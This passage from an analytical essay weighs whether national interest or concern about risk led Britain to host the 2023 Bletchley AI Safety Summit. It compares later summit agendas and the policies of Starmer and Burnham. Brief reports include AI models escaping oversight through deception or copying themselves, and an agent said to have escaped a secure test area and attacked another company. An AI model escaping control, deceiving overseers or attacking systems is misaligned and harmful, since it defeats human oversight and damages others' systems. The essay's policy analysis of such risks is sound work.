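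The government also risked its relations with the AI companies soon afterwards. By TIME's account, it asked them that summer for access to their models' weights, which would have allowed deeper tests than a chat window. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, relations grew strained, and the government dropped the request. Clifford told MPs in November that Britain had not asked for the weights, though he may have meant only the agreements under negotiation at the time. If TIME is right, officials were willing to annoy firms that a government seeking investment would have tried to please. The chance of their doing so might be 0.4 if they believed in the danger and 0.2 if they were exploiting public alarm, which is three decibels of evidence for belief. This is better evidence of what the officials believed than of what Sunak believed, and it bears more on the summer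 than on the decision in June.

The two causes were also connected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made politicians want to talk about AI, and the same rapid progress made scientists and company heads more worried about it. Phillips and his colleagues had heard frightening things from researchers before the public had used a chatbot, but the government had not held a summit, so ChatGPT was probably necessary for Bletchley. It did not make the warnings inevitable, because the companies had commercial reasons to keep quiet and the scientists could have disagreed more than they did. Concern about risk was therefore a separate contributing cause.

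The best test of this conclusion would be the first government paper proposing a summit. If officials wrote it in April for a general meeting on AI and the economy, then added safety after 30 May, Britain's interests would explain the decision to host, and the warnings would explain only the theme. If the paper started from what Sunak had heard on 24 May, concern about risk would help to explain both the decision and the theme.

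## What other host countries put on the agenda

Other countries also wanted prestige, investment and influence from AI. Since 2023 Japan, South Korea, France, India and Switzerland have led international talks on AI or offered to, and their governments gave reasons much like Britain's. If these motives were enough to make a host choose frontier safety, we would expect some of these governments to have chosen it too.

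### Japan and the Hiroshima process

Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, is the closest comparison because it acted in the same year. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). RTÉ reported on 20 May that the leaders suggested it discuss governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The leaders already knew of the pause letter, and Sam Altman had told American lawmakers that week that regulating AI was essential. Sunak met Altman and the other company heads in Downing Street on 24 May.

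The G7's discussion of AI was still broad in September 2023. Its technology ministers met online on 7 September, the day Britain's Taskforce published its first report on frontier risk. They had asked the OECD what worried the member countries, and its list included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. A speaker in Canada's parliament, quoted by openparliament.ca, said that disinformation came first in the OECD's findings and that the other main risks were copyright, privacy and bias.

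The G7 leaders welcomed the finished code of conduct on 30 October, two days before Bletchley, in a statement reproduced in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2023). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out 11 voluntary actions. The first is to test for seven kinds of risk. Three of them would also have fit the Bletchley agenda: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, privacy and disinformation. Later actions cover watermarks, personal data, copyright, and the use of AI against climate change and disease.

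Japan's process therefore covered severe risks, but only late and as a small part of a long list. The ministers' ten draft principles of September mentioned neither weapons nor self-copying models. The additions may have come from the promises that American companies made to the White House in July, since Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* notes that the code built on those promises. British officials may also have asked for the additions, because the same civil servants were preparing both meetings.

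Japan's interests resembled Britain's in several ways. According to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, Japanese officials recognised that they could not set the world's standards through market power, as the United States could, or lead global standard-setting, as the European Union did. They instead sought agreement on principles that would let different national rules work together, and it helped that Japan was fairly neutral and the only Asian member of the G7. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) reports that Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, placed Japan in the "middle ground" between promoters and regulators of AI and thought it important to show Japanese leadership. Fumio Kishida, the prime minister, may have had a personal motive too. He represented a Hiroshima constituency, and a year later was still pledging to lead the world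 on rules for generative AI, according to KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework*.

According to CSIS, the Japanese public was much less anxious than Western publics about AI that might threaten humanity's survival, and almost nobody in Japan was discussing strict precautionary rules. Japan had many of Britain's motives but less of the fear, and it produced a broad agenda, as the safety-concern explanation would predict. But an opportunistic Japanese prime minister might also have chosen a broad agenda, since there is little to gain from offering to protect voters from something that does not worry them.

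### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired an online session for leaders, and ministers met in Seoul the next day.

Korean officials were open about what they hoped to gain. The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* reported that Yoon's science chief, Park Sang-wook, expected the summit to increase South Korea's global influence and help it become an "AI G3 country", one of the world's top three. Britain had advertised itself as third in the world when it announced Bletchley, so the two hosts wanted much the same ranking. The Asia Business Daily also reported that Yoon's office stressed that national leaders had agreed the Seoul Declaration, whereas ministers had agreed the Bletchley one.

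South Korea broadened the agenda. Before the summit, Wang Yun-jong, a national security official, said that it would add innovation and inclusivity to safety and discuss AI's benefits and risks "in a balanced manner" (*AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, The Korea Times, 2024). The event's title, the AI Seoul Summit, also dropped the word "Safety".

Severe risks still had a large share of the agenda at Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the texts that leaders and ministers agreed. The ministers' statement has 13 paragraphs under the headings of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Six are about safety, and three of those deal mainly with severe risks from frontier models, such as models helping private groups to make chemical or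 biological weapons, or escaping human oversight through deception. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. China attended the summit but did not join them.

It is hard to tell how much of this South Korea chose, but the evidence suggests that it wanted the broader agenda and that the attention to severe risks came largely from Britain. In the month before the summit, Michelle Donelan spoke mainly about safety, while her Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion" (UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*). Afterwards, British officials put risk thresholds first in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, while Yoon's office emphasised the wider agenda. The ministers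 also thanked the two co-chairs for their work "on the agendas of safety, and sustainability and resilience", which may mean that Britain led on safety and South Korea on the other two.

Yoon had shown the same preference before he hosted a summit. When he joined the Bletchley summit by video in November 2023, he called for fair opportunities to compete and for everyone to share in the benefits of digital technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*. He would probably have given severe risks less space on the Seoul agenda if Britain had not been his co-host.

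### Paris and Delhi

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries. The programme centred on innovation and the practical uses of AI, and also covered its effects on jobs and the environment. The organisers put severe risks under a theme called "Trust in AI", where they planned to discuss the International AI Safety Report, the study commissioned from Yoshua Bengio at Bletchley. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

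President Emmanuel Macron used the event to promote French business. He told AI companies that French nuclear power stations could supply the electricity they needed, declared Europe "back in the race", and announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in French AI. Sunak had kept his investment event separate, but Macron courted investors at the AI summit itself, as would be expected of a host who wanted business. France also launched a $400 million foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition on AI's environmental impact. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

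India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and held it in Delhi from 16 February 2026. Its themes were "People, Planet and Progress", and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. The others covered growth, access to computing, social inclusion, skills, science and efficiency. At a trade fair with more than 300 exhibitors, Indian developers launched new models, including one that works in 22 Indian languages. The government promised over 20,000 more AI chips for its public computing scheme, and Microsoft said it was on track to spend $50 billion on bringing AI to lower-income countries by 2030. Modi had had a difficult year in foreign policy, and the summit let him present India as an AI power and a voice for poorer countries. The United States withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's panel had published shortly before the summit.

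The Paris and Delhi summits attracted powerful guests with broader agendas, which weakens one argument that Britain chose frontier safety out of self-interest, namely that no other subject would have drawn such people. JD Vance, the American vice-president, went to Paris as his predecessor had gone to Bletchley, and China sent a vice-premier, who far outranked Wu Zhaohui, its representative at Bletchley. More than 20 heads of state or government went to Delhi, along with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. By then, however, AI mattered far more to every government than it had in 2023, and Britain, by hosting the first summit of its kind, had already shown that leaders would travel to discuss it.

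### Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and its ministers have been open about their interests. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, proposed the idea at the Paris summit and said it would be good "to position Switzerland with its universities and companies" (Swissinfo, *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). The government's export agency wrote that the country wanted to be seen as a research and innovation hub and that human rights would be one focus (Switzerland Global Enterprise, *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027*, 2025). Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, confirmed the offer in Delhi and called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" (Swissinfo).

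On 12 August 2026, 18 months after Rösti's suggestion, Swiss ministers chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). A month earlier, speaking for about 40 countries at a United Nations meeting, Rösti had named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Severe risks from frontier AI could still get a larger place on the agenda, because the organisers have left the framework "sufficiently open" to allow for developments in the field (Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)).

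Switzerland wanted to host a summit before it had a subject, as one would expect if its main motive were national interest. Sunak's first announcement already named safety as the theme, which is modest evidence that concern about AI influenced the British decision from the start. The evidence is weaker because Switzerland was joining an established series, and countries naturally volunteer to host those before they have a programme.

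### The six agendas compared

| Meeting | What the host hoped to gain | Main themes | Place of severe risks | Main outputs | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process, 2023 | Leadership on rules that work across borders | Generative AI, including copyright and disinformation | Three of seven risks in one of 11 actions | Guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct | No G7 member |
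| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Leadership on AI safety, jobs and investment | Misuse and loss of control | The centre of the agenda | Declaration, testing plan, scientific report, AISI | China, from the testing plan |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Global influence and a place in the top three | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | About a quarter of the ministers' main paragraphs | Leaders' declaration, plan for risk thresholds, network of safety institutes | China |
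| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Investment and a leading role for France and Europe | Innovation, public-interest AI, jobs, environment | Part of one theme | Investment pledges, a foundation, statement on inclusive AI | The United States and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February 2026 | Recognition as an AI power | People, Planet and Progress | Part of one working group out of seven | New Indian models, computing plans, investment pledges | The United States, from the accompanying safety report |
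| Geneva AI Summit, June 2027 | Standing for Swiss research, companies and diplomacy | Innovation and trust | Not yet settled | Not yet held | Not yet held |

Of the six summits, only Bletchley had a host that confined the official agenda to severe risks. All the hosts wanted influence and recognition, and most also wanted investment, yet they chose different subjects. On a simple reading, those motives therefore do not determine a summit's subject.

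The comparison also counts against a simple version of the safety-concern explanation, in which warnings alone determined the summit's subject. Every later host could read the public warnings of 2023. Macron even had a long scientific report on the dangers two weeks before his summit, but still gave them little space on the agenda. Something about Britain made its government more receptive, perhaps Sunak's own interest, advisers who already knew the field, or easy access to the company heads.

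### Other reasons for the different agendas

Later hosts had a reason to avoid Britain's subject, because a second summit confined to frontier safety would have looked like a repeat and its host could not have claimed to be first. A defender of the national-interest explanation can count the later summits as support, since each government chose a subject that distinguished it from the last host, just as Britain had distinguished itself from the G7. Yoon's remarks at Bletchley partly counter this argument. He was already asking for shared benefits when he had no predecessor to distinguish himself from, so the wish to be different cannot be his whole reason.

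American policy also changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration put innovation and competition ahead of safety, and Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. A host who wanted American support then had less reason to emphasise catastrophe. But the leaders at Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, eight months before Trump took office. The change in American policy may explain the tone in Paris and much of the agenda in Delhi, but it cannot explain why France dropped "safety" from the title.

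Hosts also chose subjects that suited their assets. Macron had nuclear power to offer, and Modi had a huge market and models for Indian languages. The Swiss had Geneva's international organisations and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, as their delegate. At Seoul, ministers encouraged the use of low-power AI chips, which suited South Korea as a chipmaker. If motives and assets together determine the subject, six hosts with different assets should have produced different agendas, so the variety in the table would not be evidence against national interest. This defence works only if Britain's assets suited frontier safety much better than any other subject, but they suited medicine at least as well.

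The hosts' motives also differed. Britain was the only one that had just left the European Union. Japan was mainly positioning itself between Washington and Brussels. India wanted to speak for poorer countries, so a narrow agenda about a handful of rich companies appealed to it less.

The problems of timing don't affect the Japanese case, because Japan chose its subject before Bletchley and before American policy changed. But Kishida was chairing the G7, an existing group whose seven governments had to agree on the subject. The G7 had also already asked for help from the OECD, which had worked on AI principles since 2016. Even if the Japanese government had wanted to discuss only loss of control, it might not have been able to.

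Britain's choice of agenda was also not independent of Japan's. The G7 set up the Hiroshima process 18 days before Sunak announced his summit, and British ministers later gave it as a reason for leaving bias and misinformation off the summit's agenda. If Japan had chosen frontier safety, Britain might well have chosen a different topic.

### How much five other hosts can show

The two people discussed earlier put the probability that interests alone would lead a host to frontier safety at 0.2 and 0.6, so they put the probability of a broader agenda at 0.8 and 0.4. Each host that chooses a broader agenda therefore makes the lower estimate twice as credible relative to the higher one, which is three decibels of evidence on Fairfield and Charman's scale. Five independent hosts in Britain's position that chose broader agendas would make it 32 times as credible relative to the higher one, or 15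 decibels.

The real cases are much weaker evidence. The four hosts after Bletchley would probably have avoided its subject on either view, so the chance of each choosing it might be 0.05 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. Each host then adds only about a quarter of a decibel, and the four together add about one. Japan had to satisfy the rest of the G7, so its chances might be 0.1 and 0.3, which adds about one more. The total is about two decibels, or odds of about 1.6 to one in favour of the lower estimate. These figures are judgements, and they rest on the generous assumptions that Seoul was a broad summit and that Geneva's programme will not change. If Kishida was as free as Sunak to choose his subject, Japan would add the full three decibels, but the total would still be only four.

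## What later British governments did with the same interests

Two later British prime ministers offer a closer comparison than Japan, South Korea and the other hosts, which differed from Britain in too many ways to show what British interests alone would have produced. Keir Starmer took office after Labour won the July 2024 election, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him in July 2026. Both led a country that was still outside the European Union, growing slowly and far behind the United States and China in AI, and each presumably wanted a legacy. If those interests were enough to make Britain choose frontier safety in 2023, Starmer and Burnham had much the same reasons to keep promoting it.

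### Starmer's growth plan and the missing law

Labour at first promised stricter AI rules than Sunak, whose approach was voluntary and light-touch according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. In July 2024 the new government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as quoted in Deniston, Edwards and Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the law would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing, which they had previously done by agreement.

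Starmer's government soon put growth first. On 13 January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations, most of which concerned computing power, data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise Bletchley for Sunak, wrote the plan. Since he worked on both projects, the difference between them probably reflects what each prime minister asked for.

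The promised law never appeared. Ministers first delayed it until the summer of 2025. That July, Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, wrote that the government still had a clear "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but that any law had to fit a global approach and burden businesses as little as possible. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, Starmer's last, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that ministers instead proposed "sandboxes", controlled settings in which businesses could test new products, including AI.

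In opposition, Peter Kyle mocked Sunak for not passing an AI law, but he did not pass one as technology secretary either. By February 2025 his emphasis had shifted to how to "unleash AI and grow the economy". He may have changed his mind about the risks, but the likelier reason is that he now had to meet a growth target and deal with the American government.

### The Paris statement and AISI's new name

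In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a Downing Street spokesman said, "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest," which he defined as a balance between opportunity and security. Officials also complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little to address hard questions about national security. Twycross gave the same two reasons in July.

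The complaint about security fits the Bletchley agenda, since a government worried about severe risks might well refuse to sign a statement that neglected them. The Law Gazette wrote that Britain and the United States had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", because Britain found the text too vague while the Trump administration disliked precautionary regulation. But Britain had been content with the Bletchley Declaration, which set no binding rules and contained little about how to govern AI. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

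Others saw a commercial or diplomatic motive. Tim Flagg, who runs the trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because British companies could keep working closely with American partners. Donald Trump was about to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain, and ministers were trying to stay on good terms with him. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons suggested the refusal might be a signal to markets and trade partners rather than a major change of policy.

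Two days after the Paris summit ended, ministers renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. They gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. They also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that AISI also no longer appeared to be concentrating on loss of control. He saw the change as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that it had focused on security from the start.

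Hogarth was partly right, because ministers did remove AISI's work on bias and the manipulation of public opinion. But Sunak's summit had largely left out those subjects too, so in this respect the new remit was closer than the old one to the Bletchley agenda. If AISI ever gave up on loss of control, it did not do so for long. Its directors warned Burnham about that danger in November 2026.

### Washington's part in the change

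Much of the evidence suggests that Starmer's government was responding to Washington. Computing reported that ministers had repeatedly delayed the AI bill because they feared a backlash from the new administration. Unnamed Labour sources told *The Guardian* the same, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, shared the worry. The refusal in Paris and AISI's new name both came within four weeks of Trump's inauguration.

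Rachovitsa makes the fullest case that Britain changed course to align with the United States. She writes that the two governments proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, but the other members rejected the new name. She also reports that the United States did not take part in the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped to lead both. Britain seems to have aligned with the United States more in the terms it used than in its technical work.

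Labour's enthusiasm for growth came before American pressure, so that pressure cannot explain everything. Ministers introduced no bill in the four months between Labour's election victory and Trump's. They published the growth plan a week before Trump took office, although they already knew he would be the next president.

Pleasing Washington was itself in Britain's interest, since the government wanted to avoid tariffs, attract American investment and keep its access to American models. Britain's interests stayed much the same between 2023 and 2025, but the policy that best served them changed. Sunak could promote frontier AI safety without offending President Biden, who was also worried about AI, whereas Starmer would have had to do so while the American vice-president was telling the Paris summit that governments should put growth ahead of safety.

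The American retreat also left room for others to lead on AI safety. Just before the Paris summit, Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) asked whether Britain and the EU could now do so. Starmer mostly declined to try, even though he had an institute and a reputation to build on and Britain had chosen frontier safety in 2023 because nobody else had claimed it. Britain therefore cared more about finding a role that its main ally would accept than about finding an unclaimed one.

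If national interest was enough to explain the 2023 summit, the change in Washington could account for Starmer's retreat, but the retreat would still be a little surprising. Its probability might be 0.6 if national interest was enough and 0.8 if it was not. These figures are judgements, and they make the retreat just over one decibel of evidence that national interest was not enough, about half as much as the other host countries provide.

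### Safety testing as a national asset

AISI survived the arrival of a Labour government and then the change from Starmer to Burnham. In July 2026, Burnham moved it into a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. Britain's November 2026 budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. The government did not say how much of this was for testing.

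Three days after Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, argued that AISI had become useful for more than prestige. They called privileged access, such as AISI had to Anthropic's Mythos models, "an enabler for national security and growth". This access lets AISI look for weaknesses before companies and public services depend on a model, and Britain learns what the most advanced systems can do although it does not build them. Britain has few other advantages of this kind. Cavanaugh and Singer note that its industrial electricity costs three times as much as America's and that some data centres may have to wait fifteen years for a grid connection, but testing a model takes far less power than training one.

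Their argument about security is convincing, because early warning of what a model like Mythos can do gives defenders time to repair their software. Their argument about growth is weaker. They write that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around AISI, but ministers were already promoting that industry two years before AISI existed, and many of its customers have little to do with frontier models.

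Britain could also lose this access, because companies grant it voluntarily and the American government can interfere. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration temporarily cut off access to Fable, another Anthropic model. The journalist Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. Because Britain depends on American goodwill to test models, it has a strong reason to avoid antagonising the American government, even about safety.

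### How Burnham changed his mind

Before Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe asked people around him about AI and concluded that it was "not a priority". Burnham's advisers hoped to use AI to improve public services and spread its economic benefits beyond London. They also wanted to depend less on the United States. Most of these aims follow from Sunak's interests, with more attention to the regions, and none involves severe risk. Manthorpe wondered whether this attitude would "endure an AI shock".

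It lasted about two months. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. By the end of that month more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign, was encouraged by Burnham's decision to let an AI minister attend cabinet. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Burnham later admitted others had to persuade him to do this.

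In September Burnham told reporters that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him reconsider. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he promised to seek a global agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He also said that he did not want to be a "doom-monger". He called Britain an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. This stated the bridge motive directly, which the officials who defended China's invitation to Bletchley had avoided doing.

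Burnham spoke far more gravely to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. Two days earlier he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were, much as Sunak had in May 2023. AISI's directors had also written to him (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that AI might advance faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since July.

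Burnham's interests had changed much less than his policy. The new factors were expert warnings and alarming incidents, and he cited both, so his change of mind resembles Sunak's in the spring of 2023. But the incidents also gave him a political motive. A cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. Voters who could not reach their benefits office would expect a response regardless of Burnham's views on superintelligence.

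### The Manchester Compact and the Bletchley summit

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims, which it calls guardrails, for Burnham's proposed agreement, the "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

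| | Bletchley summit, 2023 | Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision for Britain | Whether to host, and on what subject | What to put first during a G20 presidency that rotates among members |
| Warnings ministers cited | The extinction statement and the developers' own fears | AISI's letter, talks with company heads and a cyberattack |
| Main dangers | Misuse and loss of control | AI that improves itself beyond human control, with misuse as a lesser theme |
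| National advantages in the announcement | Jobs, the size of the AI sector, freedom outside the EU | AISI's expertise, with a brief mention of jobs and growth |
| Intended result | Shared understanding and cooperation on research | Agreement on the four guardrails, with standards from AISI |
| Domestic law | No new duties for frontier developers | A cyber security law now, and a dedicated AI law only after international agreement |

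Because the G20 presidency rotates, Burnham had to choose only the summit's subject, not whether to host it. The choice of subject is the part of the 2023 summit that national interest explains least well. He could have prioritised growth, trade or the use of AI in hospitals and still welcomed the leaders of the United States and China to Manchester.

Burnham's choice was also harder to reconcile with American policy than Sunak's had been. In early September every G20 member, Britain included, had backed principles drafted under American leadership. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) says that these favour existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones. Recursive self-improvement beyond human control is still hypothetical. Washington also asked the group to create no new institutions for governing AI, according to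 The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, and Trump has called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX". A prime minister who put good relations with Washington first, as Starmer seems to have done, would probably have picked something else. But Burnham promised Trump a measured approach, and his four guardrails do not mention a new international body, so he may have designed the compact to be acceptable to Washington.

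The plan still has clear elements of self-interest. The compact is named after the city where Burnham was mayor. Enikos reports that Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to lead the G20, who built his legacy by persuading rich countries to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Doing the same for AI would give Britain influence and credit.

In early December the plan was still mostly an intention. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common international safeguards before introducing an AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament to act at home. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) pointed out that the Manchester summit is not until November 2027 and that Burnham's timetable could change a great deal by then. Burnham told MPs that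 the world could not wait that long. AISI has promised to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Krasodomski's Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China to take part.

### How Bletchley changed Britain's interests

Burnham chose a subject similar to Sunak's, although he leads a different party and did not begin as an enthusiast. A defender of the national-interest explanation could cite this as proof that British interests lead to frontier safety, but Burnham inherited much of what makes the subject attractive. Sunak had to recruit most of his experts after he announced the summit. By 2026 Britain had one of the strongest government testing teams in the world, a reputation for impartial expertise, and early access that few others could get. AISI now gives Britain a reason to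 promote AI safety, but Britain chose the subject before AISI existed.

AISI also influences what prime ministers hear. Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the letter to Burnham, was Sunak's adviser at the time of Bletchley. AISI's directors know more about frontier models than almost anyone else in government, but they lead an organisation that gains money and attention when the prime minister is worried. Without the Bletchley summit, Burnham would have depended much more on the companies' own account of the danger.

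The technology has changed as well. Sunak was reacting mainly to forecasts, whereas Burnham could point to agents that had escaped their tests, and he said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In 2026, a leader with no interest in long-term risk could support safety measures because of harm that had already occurred.

Most of these changes made frontier safety more attractive to a self-interested British government than it was in 2023. Burnham's choice therefore makes it look more likely than it was that interests alone would produce a similar agenda at Bletchley. Starmer had already inherited AISI and Britain's reputation when he turned towards growth, so his retreat is stronger evidence against an explanation based on interests alone than it first appears. However, he also faced an American government far less sympathetic to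 the subject than the one Sunak had dealt with.
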